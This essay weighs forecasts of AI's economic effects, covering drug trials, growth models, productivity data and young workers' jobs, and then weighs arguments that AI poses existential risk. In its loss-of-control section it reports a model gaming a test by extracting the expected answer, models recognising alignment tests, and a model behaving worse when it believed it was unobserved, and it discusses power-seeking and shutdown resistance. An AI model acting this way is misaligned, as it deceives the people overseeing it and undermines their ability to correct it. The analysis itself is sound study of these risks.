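The strongest reply to the slowest-step argument is that AI could speed up the slowest step too. Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, and he has statistical grounds for this, because weaker effects take more patients to detect. For a standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about 16/*d*² patients, where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. Each group therefore needs about 400 patients for a weak effect of 0.2 and 25 for a strong effect of 0.8.

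Smaller trials can finish recruiting patients sooner, but they can't shorten the wait for an outcome, which could be many years for a drug that prevents Alzheimer's. They also miss rare harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people, however well the drug works.

Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says won approval in nine months, as evidence that trials can be quick. They are a precedent for speed, but they don't show that AI can repeat it. Governments paid for much of the work in an emergency, and the virus was so common that trials soon had enough infections to compare. For Amodei's argument to apply widely, AI would have to produce unusually effective drugs. Zasocitinib and rentosertib are encouraging, but a phase 2 success rate of 40% doesn't indicate a general improvement.

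Simulation could save even more time if a computer could predict how a drug would affect people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, shows that AI can replace some slow laboratory work, but predicting what happens in a whole body is much harder. In an article about its work with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI warned that testing protein models only on a computer is often of limited value, because better scores may not mean better results in practice. In OpenAI's own experiment, specialised software had helped to select the 322 designs as promising, but 287 of them showed no binding in the laboratory. If software can't yet reliably predict whether a small protein will bind to a known target, it is far from replacing a trial in patients.

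Amodei notes that regulators already approve highly effective drugs faster, and suggests that AI could help improve the trial system or create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. The vaccines show that regulators can move quickly when governments want them to. However, governments could reform the process without better AI, so the time saved counts as a benefit of AI only if AI makes reform more likely or safer. In the 12-year example, halving the time for trials and review would cut the total to 8 years, the same as if AI did all the laboratory work instantly.

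## Estimating the benefits to economic growth

Slow steps hold back economies as well as drug development, and economists disagree widely about how much. In Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), the Stanford economist Nick Bloom cited Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add about 0.5% in total over a decade and Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% growth every year. At 20% a year, an economy would be six times as large after ten years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, a rate that doubles output every 2.6 years.

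The low estimates include only what AI saves on work people already do. The high ones assume machines will do nearly all work, including research and building more machines. Neither includes every benefit. For example, a cheap cure that keeps people out of hospital could even lower gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces.

### Acemoglu's calculation

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Under a version of Hulten's theorem, the gain equals the share of tasks that AI affects times the average cost saving. If a task accounts for 1% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy frees 0.1% of its resources for other uses.

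Acemoglu estimates that AI could help with 19.9% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments found that AI saved about 27% of labour costs, and labour makes up about 53.5% of total costs, so the saving on each task averages 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowers the figure to 0.53%, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn and many of the remaining tasks are harder.

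The table changes one input at a time and then several together.

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Firms use AI for every task it can help with | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI saves 64% of labour costs | 4.6% | 34% | 1.6% |
| Both | 19.9% | 34% | 6.8% |
| Both, and AI can help with half of all tasks | 50% | 34% | 17% |

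The 23% now looks like the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision, for which firms often had to pay for a custom system. Today they can rent a general model, and the cost of a given level of performance is falling fast. In early 2026 more than two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, according to Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*.

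The 64% comes from correcting a more optimistic calculation. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested people on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and found that each year of progress in frontier models cut the time they needed by 8%. It projects an average productivity gain of 175% on such tasks over the coming decade. Multiplying that by 19.9% of tasks and a labour share of 57% gives a total gain of about 20%. But Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, and Acemoglu's version uses the cost saving as its input, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who becomes 175% more productive finishes the same work in 36% of the time, a saving of 64%. Using 64% instead of 175% gives a total gain of about 7%.

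The last row's assumption that AI can help with half of all tasks is invented, but it isn't absurd. The 19.9% estimate predates models that could work as agents, and the best agent now succeeds on 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

*AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic applied the same framework to data on how people use Claude, and estimated that AI would add 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. That comes to between 7% and 20% over ten years. People probably bring Claude the tasks it is best at, so the upper end is doubtful. A gain of several per cent still seems more likely than Acemoglu's 0.66%, which requires AI to affect fewer than one task in twenty by the mid-2030s.

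No choice of inputs can make this formula produce explosive growth. Even if AI did every task and labour cost nothing, the saving would be 53.5%, enough to roughly double output once. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains that Acemoglu identifies four ways for AI to raise productivity, but his calculation covers only two, automating tasks and helping people to do them. It leaves out faster research and new products. Leaving out new products may be a serious omission. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites a study in which firms that invested in AI grew faster mainly because they developed new products.

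### The case for explosive growth

Doubling the number of machines in today's economy wouldn't double output, because the same number of people would have to run them. If AI and robots could do everything that people do, doubling the number of machines would double output. Part of the extra output could then be invested in more machines, which would produce more output.

Suppose this economy invests 25% of its output, each dollar's worth of machines produces 60 cents of output a year, and 5% of the machines wear out annually. The stock of machines then grows by 25% × 0.6 − 5%, or 10% a year, and output grows with it. If better technology doubles what each dollar's worth of machines produces, growth rises to 25%, and another doubling raises it to 55%. Automation therefore makes growth fast, and growth accelerates as research continues to improve the technology.

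Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when this happens in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In a simplified version of their model, output is

*Y* = *A* × *M*^*a*

Here *M* is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and *A* is the level of technology. The number of people is fixed. If the stock of machines grows by 1%, output rises by *a*% directly and research effort rises by *b*%. The return to research, ρ, has the same meaning as in the earlier test for AI research but now applies to technology in general. Growth accelerates if

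*a* + *b* × ρ > 1

When this holds, 1% more machines eventually leads to more than 1% more output, so each round leaves proportionally more to invest in the next. Suppose ρ is one-third. If *a* and *b* are both 0.4, roughly capital's share of income today, the left side is 0.53 and growth doesn't accelerate. With full automation, both are 1 and the left side is 1.33. Growth starts to accelerate when *a* and *b* pass 0.75.

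In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine reasons AI might not cause explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of aligning AI. They thought most of these were unlikely to prevent growth about ten times as fast as today's. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

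### The weak-link reply

The formula above assumes that plentiful machine output can fairly easily make up for work that machines can't do. Critics reply that many tasks complement one another. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses but no extra nurses can't treat many more patients.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. A high value means that more of one task can easily replace another, and zero means that it can't replace it at all. Suppose an economy has two equal halves that produce *x*₁ and *x*₂, with an elasticity of 0.5. Total output is then

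*Y* = 2/(1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂)

If both halves produce 1, the total is 1. If *x*₁ becomes infinite, the total only doubles. This is Amdahl's law again, with tasks in place of the steps in drug development.

| Share of tasks automated | Ten times the output from those tasks | Unlimited output from those tasks | Unlimited, and displaced workers do the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 4 times |
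| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The last column allows people to move to the work that remains, which the simple argument omits. It assumes that a displaced programmer makes as good a nurse as anyone else, so the truth should lie between the last two columns. For a small part of the economy, the gains are small either way. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2% to 4%.

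Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a weak-link model to American history. They found that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so productivity at a task grows faster once it is automated. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports their estimate that automation accounts for about half of past growth. Even their fastest scenario, in which everything improves at the pace of computer chips, reaches growth of only 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor objects that automation will come sooner than they assume.

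Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate until machines take over the vast majority of the weak links that limit it. These include building, nursing, repairs, mining, laboratory work and choosing which hypotheses to test. Some may remain because the law requires a human decision or customers want a human teacher or musician. Supplies of energy and raw materials would also have to keep pace.

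But weak links don't rule out explosive growth if automation moves quickly. With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited output from automated tasks, total output doubles whenever the share of tasks left to people halves. If that share halved every 2.6 years, the economy would grow by 30% a year until automation stopped. If displaced workers could also do the remaining tasks, halving the share every 5.3 years would produce the same growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a more formal model that allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The argument therefore depends largely on how soon robots can do physical work, which benchmarks of software and mathematics don't measure.

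### AI as a normal technology

Firms may also take years to make use of what AI can already do. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's set of slides based on the essay, separates this process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as a language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users try the product, then people and organisations adapt their work to it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to lag decades behind capability in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, because institutions and regulators change slowly.

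Jobs also consist of many tasks. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for code reviews and attend meetings. Imas expects reorganisation and better tools to reduce these bottlenecks fairly soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their view as models have improved. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they rejected support from people who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing, since a single product shouldn't change anyone's view of AI's future. In February 2026 they and other researchers proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). An employer can't leave an agent unsupervised if it fails unpredictably, even if it is right 90% of the time.

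*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that doesn't show that the essay is wrong. The French survey is better evidence, and it partly supports each side. Most firms adopted generative AI within about three years, much faster than factories adopted electricity. Yet most of them use general-purpose tools for support work such as administration and sales, and their productivity gains are still limited. They expect larger gains over the next three years.

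The comparison with electricity is weakest on adaptation. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, whereas a capable AI agent might do part of the work of adapting a firm, by learning its procedures, connecting its software and training its staff. Agents still do poorly on messy work, which suggests that they can't yet do much of this, but Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of decades depends on agents remaining unable to do it.

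### Productivity and growth so far

American productivity growth has sped up. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the full year it rose by 2.4%, while hours worked rose by only 0.2%. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle but only slightly above the average of 2.2% since 1947.

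If AI had caused the whole 0.8 percentage point increase, its effect would already be about 12 times what Acemoglu predicted. But Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, dates the faster growth from mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out and when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. AI could be helping to sustain the faster growth, but it is unlikely to be the only thing that started it.

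In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote that the United States was entering a "harvest phase", in which earlier investment in AI begins to pay off. He added that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm this (Fortune, 2026). Part of his evidence was economic growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. The official figure for that quarter is now 0.2% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

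Revisions can easily hide an effect as small as the one Acemoglu predicts. The bureau first put third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%, then revised it to 4.9%. That revision raised the level of productivity by about 0.3%, half of what Acemoglu expects from AI in a decade.

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, but much of AI's visible contribution came from building it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first estimate. Investment in housing fell by 3.3% as data centres displaced home building, and chip imports reduced the GDP figure. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if it is never used profitably. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year.

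### Young workers

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among workers at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of their peers in other occupations, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier.

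The 19% is the relative gap between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others, and 0.89/1.10 is about 0.81. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

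The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Part of the gap also opened before generative AI was in wide use. They therefore don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. But fewer contracts ended too, and firms that used AI intensively showed no clear difference in total employment. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. However, the Bank of Canada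 found that unemployed people from exposed occupations had more trouble finding work, although workers in those occupations were no more likely to lose or leave their jobs.

We would expect slower hiring with few layoffs if firms were cautiously replacing junior work with AI, but a weak market for graduates would look similar. Even if AI is responsible, total employment could remain stable for years while one generation misses the early jobs in which people learn a profession.

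### Who receives the gains

Workers' pay has not kept up with productivity. In the year to the third quarter, real hourly pay and benefits rose by 0.7%, while productivity rose by 2.4%. Labour's share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure, by which 2026 is set to be the only year since 1929 when workers receive less than half of national income. The data don't show how much of this is due to AI.

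Workers' incomes would be less secure under forecasts of faster growth. In a weak-link economy, automated tasks become so cheap that most income goes to whoever does the scarce remaining ones. If people do them, their pay should rise with output. Explosive growth requires machines to do nearly everything. Employers would then have no reason to pay a person more than the cost of a machine that could do the same job, so people would need income from something other than work.

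An economy ten times as large would therefore not automatically make everyone rich. If labour's share fell from 52.7% to 5.3% as output grew tenfold, total pay would stay the same, and all the gains would go to the owners of machines, land and other capital. People who promise abundance assume either that ownership will be widespread or that governments will tax the owners and share the proceeds. A 10% tax on the extra output would raise the equivalent of 90% of today's GDP, but governments would have to pass it while the owners were becoming far richer and more powerful.

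Customers gain if competition forces prices down. The falling cost of using AI suggests that model developers pass on much of the benefit of their improvements, but the firms that use AI may not do the same. In the Banque de France survey, firms expected higher productivity and slightly fewer jobs over the next three years, but no significant fall in their own prices. If they are right, their owners would receive much of the benefit, at least at first.

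Countries that own few chips or leading models would gain mainly as customers. Those that export cheap office work, such as answering calls or processing documents, could lose income if their foreign clients switched to AI. Rich countries can tax profits at home to support their own displaced workers, but no existing tax would send a share of those profits to call-centre workers abroad who lose their jobs.

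## Deciding whether a risk is existential

An existential risk threatens a loss from which humanity could never recover. Mass unemployment would be a disaster for the people who lost their jobs, but it is not an existential risk because a society could recover from it.

### What the definition includes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal loss that its owner can endure. A genocide is local but terminal, meaning that it annihilates its victims or cripples them for good. An existential risk is global and terminal. It would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

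Bostrom's 2013 definition, which the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*, also covers extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of potential, but specifies that the extinction must be premature. Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that "premature" is needed because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). In *The precipice* (2020), he divides such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia.

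The table applies these definitions to examples, most of them from Bostrom and Greaves.

| Outcome | Existential? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies in the next century | Yes | Premature extinction |
| A few survivors of a war live by subsistence farming, and advanced civilisation never returns | Yes | Unrecoverable collapse |
| An oppressive government controls the whole world for good | Yes | Unrecoverable dystopia |
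| A Nazi-style empire falls after ten years | No | Humanity could recover |
| India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war | No | It would kill millions but leave most of the world able to rebuild |
| A severe global recession | No | Economies recover |
| Equally intelligent and sentient successors replace humans and flourish | Not necessarily | Much of what people value might continue |

Whether a risk is existential depends more on whether the damage is permanent than on how many people die. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the second war would kill only 80 million more than the first, yet Parfit thought it many times worse. If humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years, and survivors of the first war would need 1,000 years to rebuild, the first war would destroy about 1% of humanity's future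 and the second would destroy all of it. A permanent world tyranny could also be existential, even if it killed very few people.

But permanence is hard to judge. As Greaves points out, nobody living just after a global takeover could be certain that it would last forever. We can only estimate the chance that it would.

A risk can be existential even if it is extremely unlikely. When physicists prepared the first atomic bomb test, some feared it would ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people had to act on what they knew. The label describes how much humanity could lose, so it doesn't by itself show that a risk deserves much attention.

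### The argument about losing control

The best-known argument that AI poses an existential risk has four premises:

1. People will build AI agents that can plan, and that outperform people at work that brings power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion.
2. Some of these agents will have aims that differ from those their developers intended.
3. Power is useful for most aims, so these agents will tend to seek it.
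4. People may be unable to correct or stop them.

If all four are true, AI systems could take control from humanity and keep it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a longer version of this argument, with six premises and a deadline of 2070. Even if AI systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage, the last two premises must still hold: their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

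Carlsmith contrasts capable AI agents that have the wrong aims with ordinary accidents. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas such an agent would work against the people trying to contain it.

The first premise is the strongest of the four. Carlsmith supports it by arguing that companies will have strong incentives to build such agents. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that language models only predict text, and that the parts of an agent that set goals and plan are ordinary software that engineers can understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reply that there is no sharp line between prediction and goal-directed action, since predicting the physical world well may require running experiments. A simpler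 reply is that in today's agents the software around the model mostly carries out commands, while the model decides what to do next, and developers use reinforcement learning to make it better at this.

For the second premise, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives every living person tumours, because that is the quickest way to test treatments. This is an example of reward misspecification, in which developers reward something other than what they want. A model can also learn the wrong aim from good rewards. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

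Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that some misalignment is likely but argues that this proves very little. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument for existential risk requires systems so badly misaligned that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity, and the known examples involve much milder failures, often in very simple systems. Modern language models also understand what people mean. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o Russell's goal and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

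The reply is that a model can understand what people want without acting on it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR caught extracting the expected answer to a test, could presumably have explained why its testers would object. A model's good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act if it can tell that someone is testing it. Amodei reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. He also describes an earlier experiment in which a model behaved worse after its internal workings were altered to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it. These findings are a good answer to Thorstad's point about understanding, but they don't show misalignment as severe as the argument requires.

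### Would most agents seek power?

Bostrom is the best-known defender of the third premise, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. A simple example shows its appeal. Suppose that shutting an agent down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets it choose among 99 others. If we know nothing about its preferences, each outcome is equally likely to be its favorite, so there is a 99% chance that it would prefer to stay on.

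Thorstad replies that something can be useful for an agent's goal without the agent pursuing it by any means necessary. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent that preferred not to be shut down might likewise refuse to harm anyone to prevent it. To establish an existential risk, defenders of the premise must show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower everyone permanently.

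Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of Bostrom's claim with a mathematical model in which agents maximise expected utility (the average value of possible outcomes, weighted by probability) and an observer knows nothing about their goals. He proves that, under several definitions of power, such an agent is more likely than not to choose more power. But he also proves that no definition can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts the agent's choice.

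For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two kinds of power. It can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3 in 12, with the others at 1 in 12 each.

| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
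| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best one. So we can't say which option offers more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can satisfy almost any goal. The third premise is therefore most convincing for a superintelligence that could take over easily, and much less convincing for an agent with many strong rivals. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and developers don't choose goals at random.

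Amodei rejects the idea that training inevitably produces power-seekers. He finds that models learn a range of humanlike personalities from their training text, rather than pursuing one narrow goal. He still thinks they could become dangerous in other ways. A model might conclude that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals, or that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. These possibilities make the third premise less essential, since a powerful agent could destroy humanity without wanting power for its own sake. But they also make the argument vaguer and harder to test.

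### Could people correct it?

Yudkowsky and Soares take the strongest position on the fourth premise. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they believe that anyone who builds superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that this kind of conclusion needs strong additional premises. An agent would not necessarily resist shutdown to a catastrophic degree even if staying on helped it achieve its goals, and experiments so far provide too little evidence that it would.

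People could also use well-behaved AI systems to restrain dangerous ones. Amodei replies that companies train their models in similar ways, so the models could all fail together, and that some weapons favour the attacker even when most systems are on the defenders' side. This shows that a balance of power might fail, but not that it probably would. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book adds that the book leaves open what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. Developers may have several chances to learn if weaker systems misbehave in ways that people can see and fix, but they may have none if the first serious failure involves a system that can already defeat every safeguard.

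The argument that humans will lose control of AI is strong enough to take seriously but far from a proof. It is weakest on how severe misalignment will be and whether people will notice it in time.

### Other ways AI could cause a catastrophe

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines a national security adviser facing a new country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He lists five dangers: the country might have hostile aims of its own, terrorists might use it to cause destruction, a dictator or company might use it to seize power, it might disrupt the economy, and the rapid changes it brought might have harmful side effects.

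Not all of these risks are existential. The next table sets out what would have to happen for four risks other than loss of control to become existential. Bostrom discusses pandemics and nuclear war, and Amodei argues that most of the steps involving AI are plausible.

| Danger | AI provides the means | Someone uses it or lets it happen | Humanity can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | AI helps an unskilled person make a pathogen | One such person attacks | The disease kills everyone or ends civilisation |
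| Great-power war | AI weakens nuclear deterrence | Large nuclear powers fight | Survivors can't rebuild |
| Concentration of power | One group gains far stronger AI | It seizes control of the world | Nobody can overthrow it |
| Gradual loss of influence | Machines do nearly all valuable work | Governments stop needing citizens | People can't regain control |

A pandemic is the easiest of these risks to imagine. People with the skill to make a biological weapon have usually had careers and a lot to lose. Most people who want to kill indiscriminately have lacked that skill, and Amodei fears that AI will give it to them. He says Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

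The objection he takes most seriously is that few violent people would have the patience to spend months working on a weapon that might infect them too. He replies that an attack only has to happen once. If 1,000 people had the means and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking in any given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 10% in one year and 63% over ten years.

Such an attack could kill millions, which would be catastrophic but not existential. To threaten extinction, a disease would have to reach isolated communities and overcome every attempt to contain it. A more likely candidate is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Other organisms might be unable to digest mirror organisms, which in the worst case could spread unchecked and destroy all life on Earth. Scientists estimated in 2024 that someone could plausibly create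 mirror bacteria within one to a few decades, but their effects are very uncertain.

A great-power war fought with conventional weapons would also be catastrophic but not existential. Bostrom treats all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia as existential because nobody can be sure humanity would survive the effects on the climate or rebuild afterwards. AI could make such a war more likely. Amodei suggests it might find hidden nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. States could protect their weapons with their own AI, but only if it were about as good as their rivals'.

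Concentration of power is the risk that could most clearly become permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. With autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, a ruler would need far fewer of them, and a world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it. Rival states could prevent this by keeping comparable AI, but Amodei worries that whoever leads could use AI to improve AI and pull further ahead. Even if the balance held, it might leave several dictatorships that their own citizens could never overthrow. Tyranny in one country would be catastrophic, but it would be existential if it were permanent and covered the whole world.

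People could also lose influence without anyone seizing it. Amodei argues that democracy depends partly on governments and businesses needing ordinary people's work. If machines did nearly all that work, a small group of owners could come to control policy. One objection is that people would keep some economic value by specialising in work where AI's advantage over them was smallest. Amodei replies that if AI were thousands of times more productive, even small costs of dealing with people could outweigh the value of hiring them. Probably the better objection is that voters could act while they still had power, but a slow decline might never give them an obvious moment to do so.

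This last danger is existential only if people can't reverse it. It resembles what Bostrom calls a whimper, in which a civilisation survives but gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything people value. Of the four cases, this one has the least evidence that the harm would be permanent, because nobody knows whether people who lost their economic importance could regain political control.

### Counting future generations

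Many philosophers prioritize existential risks because so many people could live in the future. They argue that if humanity could last for millions of years, even a tiny reduction in the risk would be worth more than almost anything else we could do.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad tests this with a simple model. Each century of human life has the same value *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

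*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4 centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that we can remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk, but none of the risk in later centuries.

1. If humanity survives this century, it gains the value of this century and an expected future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together they are worth *v*/*r*.
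2. Our action raises the probability of survival by *f* × *r*.
3. The action is therefore worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, which is just *f* × *v*.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is large or small. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of gaining 5 centuries of value, while halving a 2% risk adds 1 point to the chance of gaining 50. Either way, the gain is worth half a century. When the risk is high, we can remove more of it, but humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. So someone who thinks humanity faces great danger in every century can't also claim that reducing this century's danger has astronomical value.

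Thorstad then assumes that later centuries are worth more, for example because more people are alive and they live better. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Value of later centuries | 20% risk per century | 0.2% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 50 |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |

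Growth greatly strengthens the long-term argument, but mainly if the risk is low. The best way to reconcile a high present risk with a valuable future is to suppose that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century thereafter, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries, even without growth. That value falls to 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

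Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly, since more powerful technology could bring greater risks. Others hope that humanity will become wiser or more united, but he finds these hopes vague and probably too weak. A world government, for instance, would protect at most 20 times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population. By this measure, its reason to reduce the risk would be at most 20 times as strong, but the argument needs a far larger change.

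Thorstad's model is less persuasive if we are uncertain about the future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this century. Surviving this century is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10,000, or about 1,000 centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, which is worth about 20 centuries. That is 200 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. To avoid this conclusion, Thorstad would need to be almost certain that lasting safety is unachievable.

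AI may affect that probability more than anything else. Thorstad sets aside one argument for lasting safety, that AI could put civilisation under a single authority capable of managing every other risk. But such an authority could also ruin humanity's future by imposing a permanent tyranny.

The long-term argument also depends on ethics. Greaves notes that extinction is enormously bad if we add up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but that this is less clear on views that count only effects on particular people. Someone with such a view may see no loss if future people never exist, but could still regard a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe because its victims would exist and suffer.

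### Counting only people alive today

One can argue for reducing extinction risk by counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. If a policy lowered the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, say from 2% to 1.9%, it would save 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million, lives in expectation. If the policy cost $1 trillion, that would be $125,000 per life, which is cheap by the standards of safety rules in rich countries.

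This argument doesn't depend on how long humanity will last or whether people who don't yet exist matter. But permanence no longer has special weight. A disaster that kills 99% of people counts 99% as much as extinction, and if a pandemic would kill a tenth of humanity, lowering its probability by the same 0.1 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Governments would then have reason to prevent catastrophes of every size, including many unrelated to AI.

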